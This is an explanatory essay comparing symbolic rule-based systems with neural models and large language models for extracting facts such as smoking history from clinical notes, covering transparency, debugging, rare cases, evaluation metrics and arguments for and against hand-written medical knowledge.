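# Symbolic and Deep Learning Systems for High-Stakes Clinical Language Understanding: Transparency, Debugging and Rare Cases

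## Clinical text, the two kinds of system, and rare cases

Clinical language understanding software turns the free text of medical records into facts that a computer can sort, count and act on. Doctors and nurses record much of what they learn about patients in prose, and a hospital holds far more of it than its staff could reread. Software can search that prose for patients who meet given criteria, assign billing codes or fill a research database. Developers can build the software from knowledge that people have written down, such as grammars, dictionaries and rules, or they can let a program learn patterns from data. Researchers disagree about which approach suits high-stakes medical work. Some favour hand-written knowledge, partly because they consider failures on rare cases unacceptable in such work.

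Lung cancer screening is a good example of the task. The usual American rule comes from the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), whose *Final Recommendation Statement* (2021) recommends a yearly low-dose CT scan for people aged 50 to 80 who have smoked at least 20 pack-years and who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. One pack-year is a pack a day for a year. A program that could find the pack-years and the quitting date in a patient's notes could trigger an invitation to screening.

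Such a program could help many patients. *Who is eligible for lung cancer screening, and where are they?* reports that only about 17% of eligible Americans get screened, and that one cause is the difficulty of working out who is eligible. The structured fields that staff fill in often don't show whether a patient qualifies. In *Lung cancer screening completion rates and neighborhood disadvantage among primary care patients*, researchers could not count the eligible patients in one health system because so much of the smoking data was missing.

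### What clinical text looks like

Radiology and pathology reports tend to be formal and standardized, according to *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care*, a review of 226 studies by Kayira, Elyazori and colleagues (2026). Consultation notes are less tidy, because doctors type them in a hurry, nobody edits them, and the intended reader is usually a colleague who works nearby.

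*Annotating patient clinical records with syntactic chunks and named entities* (Savkov, Carroll and colleagues, 2016) reproduces real notes by British general practitioners. One begins "tel from wife pt v scared re mri next wed", meaning that the patient's wife has telephoned and the patient is very scared about an MRI scan next Wednesday. The doctor then approves a small dose of "dz", an undefined abbreviation that probably means the sedative diazepam. Another note has "o/e abd soft. no palpable faeces", where "o/e" stands for "on examination" and separates the patient's story from the doctor's findings.

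Hospital nurses write much the same way. Allvin, Carlsson and colleagues (2011), in *Characteristics of Finnish and Swedish intensive care nursing narratives*, examined nearly 900 intensive care records and found that almost no sentence had a subject and about half had no verb. The missing subject was usually the patient or the clinician. The drug name "noradrenalin" appeared in about 350 variants in the Finnish records and about 60 in the Swedish ones. Finnish changes its word endings heavily, which may explain part of the gap. The abbreviation "haemod" could stand for haemodynamics, meaning blood flow and pressure, or for haemodialysis, a treatment for kidney failure.

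Negation is common in clinical text because clinicians record what they looked for and did not find. A program that detects "faeces" or "tobacco" but misses the "no" before it extracts the opposite of what the clinician wrote.

Clinical writers also leave things out or get them slightly wrong, trusting the reader to fill in what they meant. *Design considerations for a hierarchical semantic compositional framework* (Taira, Garlid and Speier, 2023) collects several cases. In a chest X-ray report, "left apex" means the top of the upper lobe of the left lung. A doctor who writes that a patient meets the age and smoking criteria for annual screening implies an age range, a minimum number of pack-years and a limit on the time since quitting. These values depend on the guideline in force at the time. The American Cancer Society's 2018 criteria started at age 55 and 30 pack-years, while the USPSTF's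 current ones start at age 50 and 20 pack-years.

Their most instructive example is a note describing a "cumulative 30 year smoking history of 20 packs per year". Taken literally, that is 600 packs over 30 years, or less than two pack-years, which is far too little for the patient to be eligible. The doctor almost certainly meant 20 pack-years, which is exactly the USPSTF threshold. A human reader corrects the slip without noticing it, because doctors don't normally describe smoking in packs per year.

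### Symbolic systems and neural models

A symbolic system is a program that interprets text using explicit, human-written knowledge. *A Deep Representation Empowered Distant Supervision Paradigm for Clinical Information Extraction* (2018) describes a very small one from the Mayo Clinic. It uses a handwritten list of keywords for smokers, including "smoked", "cigs", "nicotine" and "tob", and a handwritten list of patterns for non-smokers, such as "denies smoking" or a "no" directly before "tobacco". If nothing matches, the program labels the patient a non-smoker.

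Because of that default, the program would file a former smoker under non-smokers if the note said "quit smokng 2019", since the typing error leaves it with none of the keywords. This would be a silent failure, a wrong or missing output with no warning. The Mayo researchers used the rules to put rough labels on 31,861 notes for training machine learning programs, and never meant them for use in a clinic.

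Larger symbolic systems add grammars and ontologies. An ontology is a formal list of concepts and the relations between them. SNOMED CT, a widely used medical ontology, records that pneumonia is a disease of the lung, so a program can count a pneumonia patient among patients with lung disease even if the word "lung" never appears. Other components handle a single job. For example, NegEx, described in *Automation of a problem list using natural language processing*, uses a simple set of text patterns to decide whether a finding is present or absent.

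A neural model, by contrast, learns its behaviour from data and stores it as numerical weights, often many millions of them, none of which has a meaning that a person wrote down. One kind, the trained classifier, learns from labelled examples to choose from a fixed set of labels. *SmokeBERT*, for instance, took four versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and trained them further on about 2,900 sentences mentioning smoking, to extract details such as pack-years and years since quitting. The other kind, the large language model (LLM), learns from very large amounts of general text and then follows instructions given in words, so a hospital can ask it for the pack-years. In *Leveraging large language models to extract smoking history from clinical notes*, Luo, Graber-Naidich and colleagues (2025) compared three LLMs (GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all now old models)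 with BERT-based classifiers on 1,683 notes that people had annotated.

Hand-built systems came first. In the 1990s Carol Friedman's group at Columbia University built MedLEE, which parsed chest X-ray reports with a hand-written grammar. In the cancer research that Kayira and colleagues reviewed, ontologies, rules and older statistical methods were the only approaches used from 2014 to 2017. Neural networks appeared in 2018 and BERT-type models in 2019, followed by LLMs. About half of the 226 studies still used rules, but only 27 used rules alone and only 7 used ontologies alone. In the rest, rules mostly prepared text for a learned model or corrected its output. Luo and colleagues similarly added rules that smooth out each patient's smoking record over time. A system that combines a neural model with symbolic rules or knowledge in this way is called a hybrid system. Hospitals therefore often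 have to decide which parts of a task to give to rules and which to a learned model, rather than choose only one.

### Transparency, explanation and debuggability

People who prefer symbolic systems often give several related reasons that sound like one. Taira and colleagues, who propose a symbolic design, write that its layered structure makes it transparent, so that it can explain how it reaches an interpretation, and that this makes it relatively straightforward to debug. They offer no data for this claim, which appears in a concept paper. The claim also combines three properties that a system can have separately.

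Transparency is the degree to which a person can see how a system produces an output. A trace, which is a record of the steps from the text to the answer, helps with this. An explanation is an account of an output given to a user, and its faithfulness is how closely it reflects what actually determined the output. Debuggability is how readily people can find an error, correct it and show that the correction has not caused new ones.

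The Mayo keyword list is very transparent. Anyone can read it in a minute, and the matching keyword is a faithful explanation of the label. But the list is harder to debug than it looks. The smoker list includes "pipe" and "pipes", so the program would label a retired plumber who "fitted pipes for 30 years" as a smoker. A programmer can find the keyword responsible in seconds, but deleting it makes the program miss people who smoke pipes. The only way to know whether the change did more good than harm is to run the new version on notes whose correct labels are already known. This is a small task for one keyword but could be a large one for thousands of interacting rules.

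LLMs produce fluent explanations on request, and some write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which resembles a symbolic system's trace. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) uses such models to assign diagnosis codes. It says that the written reasoning could in theory make the decision transparent, but that it is not faithful in current models.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *From Explainable to Interpretable Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing in Healthcare*, found that researchers use "explainable" and "interpretable" inconsistently. Their review uses "interpretable" for models that are understandable by design and "explainable" for models that are explained afterwards. Of the 42 papers they reviewed, 37 offered insight only into single outputs and 5 into the workings of the model as a whole. Insight into a single output may be enough for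 a doctor checking one patient, but an engineer who has to repair the system would probably want to understand the whole model.

### Three kinds of rare case

In statistics, the tail of a distribution is made up of the many outcomes that each occur rarely. A tail case in clinical text is one that is rare in the data, whether because of its wording, its disease or label, or its combination of facts.

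Rare wording expresses an ordinary fact in an unusual form, such as a misspelling, a private abbreviation or "packs per year" for pack-years. Savkov and colleagues noticed that a significant proportion of the words in their collection occurred only once or twice. Rare wording is also a problem for symbolic systems. *Clinical concept recognition* reports a test on sentences from American hospital records in which the dictionary-based tools cTAKES and MetaMap both scored 0.02 out of 1 on misspelt terms.

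A rare disease or label is a different problem, since the wording may be clear. The American version of the ICD-10 list of diagnoses has more than 70,000 codes. Many of them are for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, including one for sepsis from anthrax and another for sepsis after a medical procedure. Few hospitals will ever use the anthrax code. A trained classifier can only assign labels that appeared in its training data, and Motzfeldt and colleagues estimate that the standard research dataset contains about 10% of the codes on the full list. A symbolic system can include the anthrax code as soon as someone adds it.

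A rare combination of facts is the hardest to spot because each part looks familiar. Taira and colleagues quote a note that contains both "no tobacco" and "smoked 3 packs per day x 17 years". Both phrases are common, and together they describe someone who has quit after 51 pack-years. The note doesn't give a quitting date, so a system cannot determine from it whether the patient qualifies for screening. The system should abstain, which means declining to answer and passing the case to a person. The Mayo lists would match both phrases, labeling one as a non-smoker and the other as a smoker, and neither label would prompt anyone to ask when the patient quit.

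A claim that one kind of system handles rare cases better means little unless it specifies which kind of rare case. A dictionary that covers every known disease can still fail on a typing error, and a classifier that copes with typing errors may be unable to output a disease that was absent from its training data.

### How an average hides the tail

Researchers usually score these systems on precision, the share of reported findings that are right, and recall, the share of true findings that the system reports. Savkov and colleagues describe an earlier British project that searched GP notes for symptoms that women had before a diagnosis of ovarian cancer. Its precision was 0.96, but its recall was 0.46, so it missed more than half of the symptoms in the notes. A screening system with low recall leaves some eligible people without an invitation, while one with low precision invites people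 who don't qualify, which a phone call can often correct.

F1 combines the two numbers as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall than their ordinary average is. The British system's F1 is 0.62, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.71.

When a system assigns many labels, its overall F1 can be calculated in two ways. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all labels, so common labels dominate. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Suppose a common code applies to 1,000 patients, and a system finds 900 of them but also assigns the code wrongly to 100 others. Its F1 on that code is 0.9. A rare code applies to 10 patients, and the system finds one and assigns the code wrongly to nine others, for an F1 of 0.1. Across the two codes, the micro-F1 is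 0.89 and the macro-F1 is 0.5. The gap can be just as wide in proportion on real data. When Motzfeldt and colleagues tested PLM-ICD, a trained classifier from 2022, on about 1,000 diagnosis codes, its micro-F1 was 0.48 and its macro-F1 was 0.25.

Macro-F1 helps only with rare labels, however. "Smoker" is a common label, so misclassifying a smoker whose doctor uses unusual wording barely changes the score under either measure.

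A system can score well overall and still fail on most rare cases. Suppose 100 of 10,000 notes are unusually worded, and a system gets 99% of the ordinary notes right but only 40% of the unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 98.4% (9,801 plus 40 correct notes), which would look excellent in a published table. A second system that got 99.5% of the ordinary notes right and every unusual one wrong would score higher, at 98.5%.

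In the same example, the first system misreads 99 ordinary notes and 60 unusual ones, so looking only at the unusual notes would miss most of its errors. Errors in ordinary notes harm patients just as much. The unusual notes differ in that the system fails on them at a higher rate, and those failures may fall repeatedly on the patients of one doctor with odd habits. A random sample of 500 notes would contain only about five unusual ones, so a test has to seek them out to measure that rate.

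## How a symbolic system and a neural model read the same sentence

Taira and colleagues use an ordinary sentence from a chest imaging report to explain how their symbolic design would work: "There is a 5.5cm mass in the left upper lobe." A program that reads it should record a mass, its size and its location. They were still developing a prototype for tumour descriptions when they published, so the steps below describe what the parser should do, not an actual run.

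### From words to a description of the mass

The design has two parts, a knowledge base and a parser. The knowledge base, called the hierarchical semantic compositional model (HSCM), stores the possible meanings of sentences in a given field. The parser is the program that uses this knowledge to turn a sentence into a structured description. "Compositional" means that the system builds a sentence's meaning from the meanings of its parts.

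The HSCM arranges meanings in layers, with words at the bottom. Above them are concepts, such as a number, a unit of length or a part of the body. Concepts combine into propositions, which are single pieces of information such as a size or a location. Propositions fill the labelled slots in templates called frames. The frame for a mass has slots for its size, shape, density and borders. The top layer holds templates for whole topics, such as what a radiologist normally reports about smoking for screening. With that template, the system could supply a unit of smoking history that the writer left out.

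People have to decide what the model includes and how finely to divide it. One application may treat "5cm x 4cm x 3cm" as a single item, while another needs the three measurements separately. Taira and colleagues call the choice of building blocks an open research question and warn that the model gets harder to maintain as it grows.

The example sentence passes through these stages:

| Stage | What the parser has at the end of it |
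|---|---|
| Splitting the text | Ten words, with "5.5cm" as one of them |
| Looking up words | Eleven tokens, because "5.5cm" becomes "5.5" and "cm" |
| Concepts | Eight tokens: "there is" becomes one unit, "left upper lobe" becomes one body part, and "mass" calls up the mass frame |
| Propositions | "5.5" and "cm" form a size; "in" and "the left upper lobe" form a location |
| Frame | One description of a mass, with its size and location filled in |

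The parser first splits the text at spaces, then looks up each word in dictionaries of abbreviations, drug names and radiology terms to give it a rough class. It classes "mass" as an abnormal finding, "lobe" as anatomy, and "left" and "upper" as directions. It tags words missing from all the dictionaries as "unknown", and other components can then correct their spelling or infer their class from the surrounding words.

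### How the parser settles on a reading

Next the parser has to work out what the words mean together. Links in the HSCM run upward from words to larger units, and each link that a word activates produces a hypothesis. "Lobe" activates the hypothesis that the sentence names a part of the body. In a program for liver specialists, it could activate a narrower hypothesis about the anatomy of the liver. "Cm" activates the hypothesis that the sentence gives a size.

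The word "mass" activates the concept of a tumour-like mass. That concept activates the mass frame, which activates a hypothesis for each of its slots. The parser therefore looks for a density and a border, even though this sentence mentions neither. Developers can write patterns that block a hypothesis, so that the parser doesn't interpret "mass" in "bone mass density" as a tumour.

The links are deliberately generous because the parser can only find what it looks for. The tests that follow are stricter. A separate small program checks each hypothesis against the words using a local grammar, a set of rules for just one kind of unit. For a single word, the grammar may be a short pattern that includes the neighbouring words. For a size, it could be a finite state machine, which steps through a permitted sequence: a number, a unit, then perhaps an "x" and another number. "5.5" followed by "cm"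 passes the size test, but the density test fails because it finds no match.

Taira and colleagues justify this order of work with Bayes' theorem. If H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence, here the words, then

P(H | E) ∝ P(E | H) × P(H)

The left side is the probability of a reading given the words, which the parser needs. It is hard to estimate directly because a string of words could mean many things. It is easier to write down the ways doctors express a size, which is P(E | H). The activation step gives a rough idea of P(H), the probability of the reading before any test. The paper doesn't specify how to calculate either number, and a simple grammar would only return yes or no.

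Because each test runs on its own, the results can conflict. "Left", "upper" and "lobe" each pass a test as single words, and "left upper lobe" passes as a phrase, so the parser keeps the longer phrase. Other conflicts can only be resolved by using meaning. In "There is mass in the right lower lobe that is still growing", either the mass or the lobe could be growing. The parser has already built the location "in the right lower lobe", so the lobe serves as a place in this sentence and can't also be the thing that grows, which leaves the mass. If two hypotheses cover the same words, the system should log an inconsistency in the knowledge base.

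When the parser can't at first attach a word to anything, it carries the word up to the next stage, where the units are fewer and larger and the right connection may be easier to find. Taira and colleagues give the example "Mass, June 2020, 2.3cm in right lung, spiculated margins". (Spiculated margins are spiky edges, which often suggest cancer.) The sentence has no verb, and the grammar may fail to attach its last two words. The parser can then check whether any unit it has already found is a kind of thing that has margins. Masses do, so it attaches the words to the mass.

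A developer could have the system record each of these steps: the class of each word, the hypotheses, the tests that failed, the rule that settled a conflict and the words left over. If the parser put the mass in the wrong lobe, the developer could find the first wrong step in this trace.

However, the trace can't show knowledge that nobody wrote down. If no link runs from "neoplasm" to the mass frame, the parser never tests that reading, so the trace contains no failed test to notice. At best, "neoplasm" appears among the leftover words. The trace also can't show how a neural network reaches its output, and the design lets developers use one for any of these jobs. If they used one as the local grammar for sizes, the trace would contain only its output.

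### The same sentence in a neural model

A neural model has no hand-written list of masses, lobes or sizes. BERT is a convenient example because it is fairly small and its design is public. It splits text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word fragments. It would keep "mass" and "lobe" whole and would probably break "5.5cm" into "5", ".", "5" and "cm". With the full stop and two markers for the start and end of the text, the sentence would come to 16 tokens. A developer can read this stage as easily as the parser's first stage.

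The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the standard version). BERT learned these numbers in training by guessing words that its developers had hidden in ordinary text. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors. The vector for "neoplasm" will probably resemble those for "tumour" and "mass", so the model may handle the word correctly without anyone adding a link.

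At this point the vector for "mass" is the same, apart from an adjustment for its position, whether the text is about a tumour, bone density or a church service. The attention layers change that by mixing in information from the other tokens. In each layer, the model multiplies every vector by three tables of learned numbers to get three new vectors, called the query (q), the key (k) and the value (v). To update token i, it compares the query of i with the key of every token and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

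weight of token j for token i = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here q·k means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, d is the number of entries in each vector, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens. The update to token i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose "mass" could draw on only three tokens, and q·k / √d came to 2 for "cm", 1 for "lobe" and 0 for "the". The weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so "cm" would contribute most to the new vector for "mass". Each of BERT's 12 layers does this 12 times in parallel, with different learned numbers each time, then passes the results through a small network. If training has gone well, the final vector for "mass" reflects a tumour of a certain size in a certain place.

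A trained classifier's last step turns vectors into scores for its labels. It could label "5.5cm" as a size and "left upper lobe" as a location, but if a report described two masses, it would need a further step to match each size to its mass. An LLM works on similar principles but is much larger, and it usually computes each token's vector from only that token and those before it. When a user asks for the size and location, the LLM calculates a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

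For this one sentence, a developer who has BERT's files can print all 12,288 numbers the model produces after each layer (16 tokens times 768) and all 36,864 attention weights, but there is no key for interpreting them. A hospital that uses a commercial LLM over the internet normally sees only the text it sent, the text that came back and sometimes the token probabilities.

Researchers can recover some of the missing meaning, for example by probing, which means training a small classifier to predict a property such as part of speech from a model's vectors. Taira and colleagues cite probing work on BERT by Tenney and others, which found that the lower layers mostly carry local grammar and the upper layers carry more of the meaning. Taira and colleagues accept that this somewhat resembles their own hierarchy, but object that BERT arrives at it through statistical associations between words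 and that nothing ties its internal units to definitions in an ontology. A successful probe also shows only that the information is in the vectors, not that the model uses it to choose a label.

A neural model also never marks a word as unused, because the formula gives every token a weight above zero. If the model effectively ignored "spiculated margins", no step would flag it.

### A smoking note with a missing date

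The sentence about the mass has only one sensible reading. The smoking note with the contradictory phrases, which Taira and colleagues took from a research collection of clinical notes, is harder. It describes a patient widowed since 1972 who lives alone, and it contains "no tobacco, no alcohol" followed by "smoked 3 packs per day x 17 years", or 51 pack-years. At that rate the patient would have passed the 20 pack-years needed for screening in under seven years, so eligibility depends on the missing quitting date.

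The USPSTF criteria of 2021, which were still current in late 2026, exclude people who quit more than 15 years ago. Suppose the patient is 76 in December 2026, and so within the age range. They qualify if they quit in 2014 but not if they quit in 2004. Most smokers start young, so someone of that age who smoked for 17 years probably quit decades ago and doesn't qualify. But some people start late, or stop for years and start again, and the note doesn't rule this out, so someone would have to ask the patient.

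A difference of a year or two in when someone quit smoking can decide whether they meet the USPSTF criteria for lung cancer screening. *Years After He Quit Smoking, a Lung Cancer Scan Saved His Life* (Span, 2026) describes a nurse who smoked a pack a day for nearly 40 years and quit in 2007. A scan found lung cancer in 2021, about 14 years after he quit. If he had quit in 2005, he would have fallen outside the criteria.

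The answer also depends on whose rule the program applies. The American Cancer Society has dropped the limit on years since quitting, so a 76-year-old with this history meets its age and smoking criteria whatever the date. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme that covers most older Americans, keeps the 15-year limit and pays for scans only up to age 77, according to the American Lung Association's *USPSTF Lung Cancer Screening Recommendation Toolkit*. The USPSTF criteria could change too. The task force had not met for a year when the US health secretary appointed eight new members in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (2026). A program that decides eligibility needs both the facts in the note and an up-to-date rule.

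### How each system could return "never smoked"

The failures below are invented to show what evidence each system would leave for someone looking for the cause. A strong LLM of late 2026 would probably read such a short note correctly.

Suppose developers build a parser on the HSCM plan for radiology reports and later extend it to smoking. Its new grammar accepts "3 packs per day for 17 years" but not "x 17 years", because it covers "x" only between the dimensions of a mass. The parser reads "no tobacco" as a denial of tobacco use. It fails to recognize "smoked 3 packs per day x 17 years" as a smoking history, and no later stage interprets those words. When the final rule fills in smoking status, the parser has recorded a denial and nothing that contradicts it, so the rule returns "never smoked".

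A developer would find two faults in the trace. The leftover words point to a grammar that lacks a common way of writing a duration. The source of the slot's value points to the final rule, which treats "no tobacco" as a statement about the patient's whole life when it may only describe the present.

The leftover words could also have prevented the error if a developer had programmed the system to withhold "never smoked" whenever "smoked" remained unexplained, and to send the note to a person. Taira and colleagues describe how leftover words move upward, but they set no rule for withholding an answer if some remain at the end. Without such a rule, the wrong answer enters the database with no warning, and the trace helps only if somebody has a reason to open it.

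Fixing the grammar alone might not be enough. The parser would then recognize both the denial and the smoking history, but only one could fill the slot. If a precedence rule ranked explicit denials higher, the output would still be "never smoked". There would be no leftover words this time, but the trace would show which hypothesis was rejected and by which rule.

A simpler symbolic system would leave a much less informative trace. If a program checked for denials first and stopped at the first match, its whole trace would be the phrase "no tobacco". That trace would accurately show how the program got its answer, but it would omit the 51 pack-years because the program would have stopped before reaching them.

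Now suppose a trained classifier assigns one of three labels, "never", "former" or "current". In its training notes, "no tobacco, no alcohol" nearly always had the label "never". For this note, its scores are 2 for "never", 1.2 for "former" and 0 for "current". The standard conversion to probabilities divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all three, which gives 63%, 28% and 9%. The program stores only the label "never".

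If a developer had kept the probabilities, the 28% would have been a useful hint that something in the note supported a different label. A rule that sent every case below 90% confidence to a person would have caught this one, but it would miss an error the classifier made with 97% confidence.

Since there is no rule to look up, the developer has to experiment. They could delete "no tobacco" and run the note again. If the label changed to "former", the phrase had affected the result. They could also replace "x 17 years" with "for 17 years" to see whether the wording mattered. Each test takes seconds, but its result applies only to this note, and it doesn't identify the training examples that produced the association.

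Sometimes the cause is easier to find. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so a program may cut off the end of a long note before the model processes it. If the smoking history was in the part cut off, the list of tokens would show this at once.

An LLM might answer, "Never smoked. The note states 'no tobacco'." The quotation is accurate, and the answer looks just like the trace of the simple program that stopped at its first match. However, the program's trace records the step that produced its answer, while the LLM's reason is more generated text and may not reflect how the LLM reached its answer. A developer would have to run the same kind of deletion test to check it.

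Correctly returning "former smoker" does not settle whether to invite the patient, because that also depends on the quitting date. If a frame has a slot for the date, a rule can check whether the slot is empty and send the case to a person. A classifier with only three labels cannot record that the date is missing. An LLM can report the gap if it is instructed to give the date and allowed to answer "not stated". If it is asked only whether the patient qualifies, it may answer yes or no despite the missing date.

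## The theoretical case for symbolic systems, and the objections to it

A trace that leads a developer to a faulty grammar rule is useful, but it doesn't show that a hospital should build its software out of grammar rules. Taira and colleagues argue that it should, at least where a mistake could harm a patient. Their reasons appear in several parts of their paper, and together they amount to four premises:

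1. Each clinical task is narrow and stable enough for people to write down the knowledge it needs.
2. Explicit structure gives a trace, which people can use to explain an answer or find an error.
3. Models that learn from data pick up some patterns well and others badly, and rare patterns are likely to suffer.
4. In tasks that affect individual patients, failures on rare cases may be unacceptable.

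Taira and colleagues conclude that hand-written knowledge is the better foundation for medical software, although they would use neural networks for some tasks within it. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because even if all four premises are true, a symbolic system might fail on rare cases just as often as a neural model. They would also have to show that it fails less often, or at least gives a warning when it fails.

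### Population-level and patient-level tasks

Taira and colleagues apply different standards to different tasks. They call a task population-centric if it aims to estimate or improve a figure for a whole group, such as the percentage of patients who enrol in a clinical trial. If the pool of patients is large, they accept that a program may do poorly on rare or difficult wording, and they think a general-purpose model such as BERT can be quite effective. They make an exception for finding patients with rare conditions, where each missed patient is a bigger loss.

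Patient-centric tasks concern the care of one person, such as when a doctor consults software during an appointment or at a tumour board, a meeting where specialists plan a cancer patient's treatment. Taira and colleagues worry that blatant errors in these tasks would make clinicians unwilling to use the system.

The distinction is sensible, but it depends on what happens to the people a program misses, not on the kind of reading it does. Suppose 2,000 patients qualify for a trial that needs 200. A program with a recall of 60% finds 1,200 of them, which is more than enough. If 2,000 people were eligible for lung cancer screening, the same recall would leave 800 without an invitation. Both tasks involve searching notes for patients who meet a list of criteria, yet Taira and colleagues give trial recruitment as an example of a population-level task, and screening as their main example of a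 task in which ignoring rare cases may be unacceptable.

Errors that are hard to notice may be more dangerous than blatant ones. If a program gives the wrong tumour size at a tumour board, several specialists who know the case have a chance to correct it, but nobody is in a position to notice a name missing from a list of screening invitations.

Anyone who calls failures on rare cases "unacceptable" also needs to say what failure rate they would accept. No program or human reader gets every rare case right, so a ban on all such failures would rule out every way of doing the job. Most eligible Americans currently go unscreened, so a program that missed some oddly worded notes could still reach many of them. A hospital would need to know how often each option fails, on which patients, and how many of the failures someone would catch.

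### Two related arguments

Landgrebe and Smith (2019) go further in *Making AI Meaningful Again*, arguing that neural networks alone are unfit for any critical system, including those in intensive care units. They write that a network needs huge amounts of data, can only return the most probable answer, and fails without alerting the user when its input differs from its training data. They concede that rule-based programs don't generalize either, "but they report their failures".

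One of their examples shows why a network's confidence is an unreliable warning of error. A question-answering model correctly answered a question about what Nikola Tesla had spent an investor's money on, with a confidence of 0.78. When researchers replaced the question with the single word "did?", the model gave the same answer with similar confidence.

Their alternative is a hybrid system that checks bills for car-glass repairs at a German claims company, about 70,000 bills a year. Neural models correct the spelling and tag the words. The software then turns the text into logical formulae and rewrites them in simpler logics that a theorem prover can handle. If Δ is the resulting set of formulae and Ω is a list of formulae that experts have written for this type of bill, the prover looks for cases where

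Δ ⊢ φ, with φ in Ω

The symbol ⊢ means that φ follows from Δ by logic alone. If an essential step fails, the system passes the bill to a person. Landgrebe and Smith report an error rate below 0.3%, compared with 0.5% for the best human experts. They don't report how many bills the system passes on, which matters because a system that processes only easy bills can have a very low error rate. Repair bills are also much tidier than a GP's notes.

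In *Explaining Explaining* (2024), Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues start from the need for explanation. They object that most research on explainable AI produces plausible rationales after the fact without revealing how the system reached its output. They propose agents that reason with an ontology and use LLMs only for tasks that need no explanation or in which errors would not make the agent unreliable.

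In their demonstration, a man asks two simulated robots, a drone and a ground vehicle, to find the keys he has lost in his apartment. Panels on the screen show how each robot interprets the request, what is on its agenda and how it reasons. A viewer can see, for example, that the ground vehicle asks what the keys look like and where the man last saw them because its search plan lists both facts as preconditions. The panels trace the system's actual symbolic reasoning, but they aren't meant to show the machine-learned parts, such as what drives the robots' movements.

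Nirenburg and colleagues suggest such panels as an alternative to benchmarks for evaluating systems. But the panels show only how a system reached one answer. Evaluators would still have to count correct answers to measure accuracy, which the demonstration did not do.

Their division of labour is also awkward for clinical notes. They count interpreting what an agent perceives among the tasks that need explaining, and that includes reading a note. A hospital that followed their advice could not use an LLM to read notes, even though handling messy text is one of the things LLMs do best.

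### Claims that later models have overtaken

Landgrebe and Smith's examples of what neural networks could not do are out of date. They compared "The cat caught the mouse because it was slow" with the same sentence ending in "quick", and doubted whether engineers could give a network the knowledge to work out what "it" refers to. The LLMs of late 2026 routinely resolve such pronouns. Landgrebe and Smith also found in January 2019 that Google Translate turned a German sentence about ordering someone called Mehl to run into "We have ordered flour to run", because "Mehl" also means flour. A current LLM can use the rest of the sentence to recognize "Mehl" as a surname.

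Their estimate of how much data a network needs is out of date too. They wrote that a purely neural system would require billions of bills with standardised appraisals, while the German market produces only two or three million car-glass bills a year. An LLM still needs a vast amount of text for its general training, but the user doesn't have to supply that text. A hospital can give it a new task with written instructions and few or no labelled examples.

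Some of the doubts in Taira and colleagues' paper also concern older models, the newest they name being BERT and GPT-3. They object that such models learn by guessing words, which may have little to do with a clinical task, and that the models learn grammar well but reason poorly about time. Models soon improved a great deal at extracting facts from reports. The review *Intelligent Support for Radiotherapy* cites a test on CT reports of lung cancer in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, got 98.6% of the details about lesions right, compared with 84.0% for the earlier ChatGPT. These reports are much like the sentence about the 5.5cm mass, and GPT-4 read them without a hand-written grammar.

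Other objections have held up better. A model that is wrong less often can still be wrong without warning, and nobody can tell from its weights why it gave an answer. Specialist knowledge also remains a weak point. In *LLMs show accuracy in radiology numerical tasks* (2026), Nowroozi, Bondarenko and colleagues report that the LLMs' remaining errors came mainly from the conventions of radiology reports and from medical terminology, not from calculation. Taira and colleagues want people to write down those conventions.

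### Can people write the knowledge down?

The premise that clinical tasks are narrow is most convincing when applied to a system's output, because doctors have already agreed on what to record for many purposes. BI-RADS standardizes how they report breast images, RECIST standardizes how they describe a tumour's response to treatment, and the USPSTF criteria define which smoking facts matter for screening. When a guideline changes, a developer can edit a threshold without changing the grammar.

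The input is much less orderly. Taira and colleagues call the pool of possible sentences "relatively narrow", but in the same passage they describe fragments, foreign words, patients' lay descriptions and differences between novice and experienced doctors. They also argue that people can specify the necessary knowledge because they can read, whereas a neural network that analyses images may use textures that no human would notice. However, people can recognize far more wordings than they can list in advance. For example, a doctor who understands "quit smokng" at a glance would probably never think of adding it to a list.

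RadLex, a vocabulary that the Radiological Society of North America began in 2005, shows how long this work can take. *Proposing New RadLex Terms by Analyzing Free-Text Mammography Reports* (Bulu, Sippo and colleagues, 2018) noted that RadLex still had gaps after years of development, and searched reports for missing terms. RadLex now has 75,000 terms, but its coverage of real reports remains limited because radiologists vary their wording, according to AuntMinnie's *LLM outperforms RadLex for expanding terms in radiology reports*. For example, a pulmonary nodule may be called a "lung nodule", "nodular opacity" or "solitary pulmonary lesion". The article describes researchers using an LLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, to generate more terms and synonyms. People can read and correct the resulting list, so an LLM can extend a symbolic system without replacing it.

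Even a narrow set of rules may need a lot of annotated text. For *Trends in the incidence of pulmonary nodules in chest computed tomography*, Dutch researchers wrote keyword rules that find nodules and their diameters, and annotated 1,000 randomly chosen reports to develop them. A sample of that size contains most common wordings but few rare ones. If a wording occurs in a fraction p of reports, the chance that a random sample of n reports contains it at least once is

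1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A sample of 1,000 reports has an almost 100% chance of containing a wording that occurs in 1 report in 100, a 63% chance for one that occurs in 1 in 1,000, and a less than 10% chance for one that occurs in 1 in 10,000. These chances are the same whether a person reads the sample to write rules or a computer uses it to train a classifier. Hand-written rules therefore also cover rare wordings least well, unless they draw on knowledge from outside the sample.

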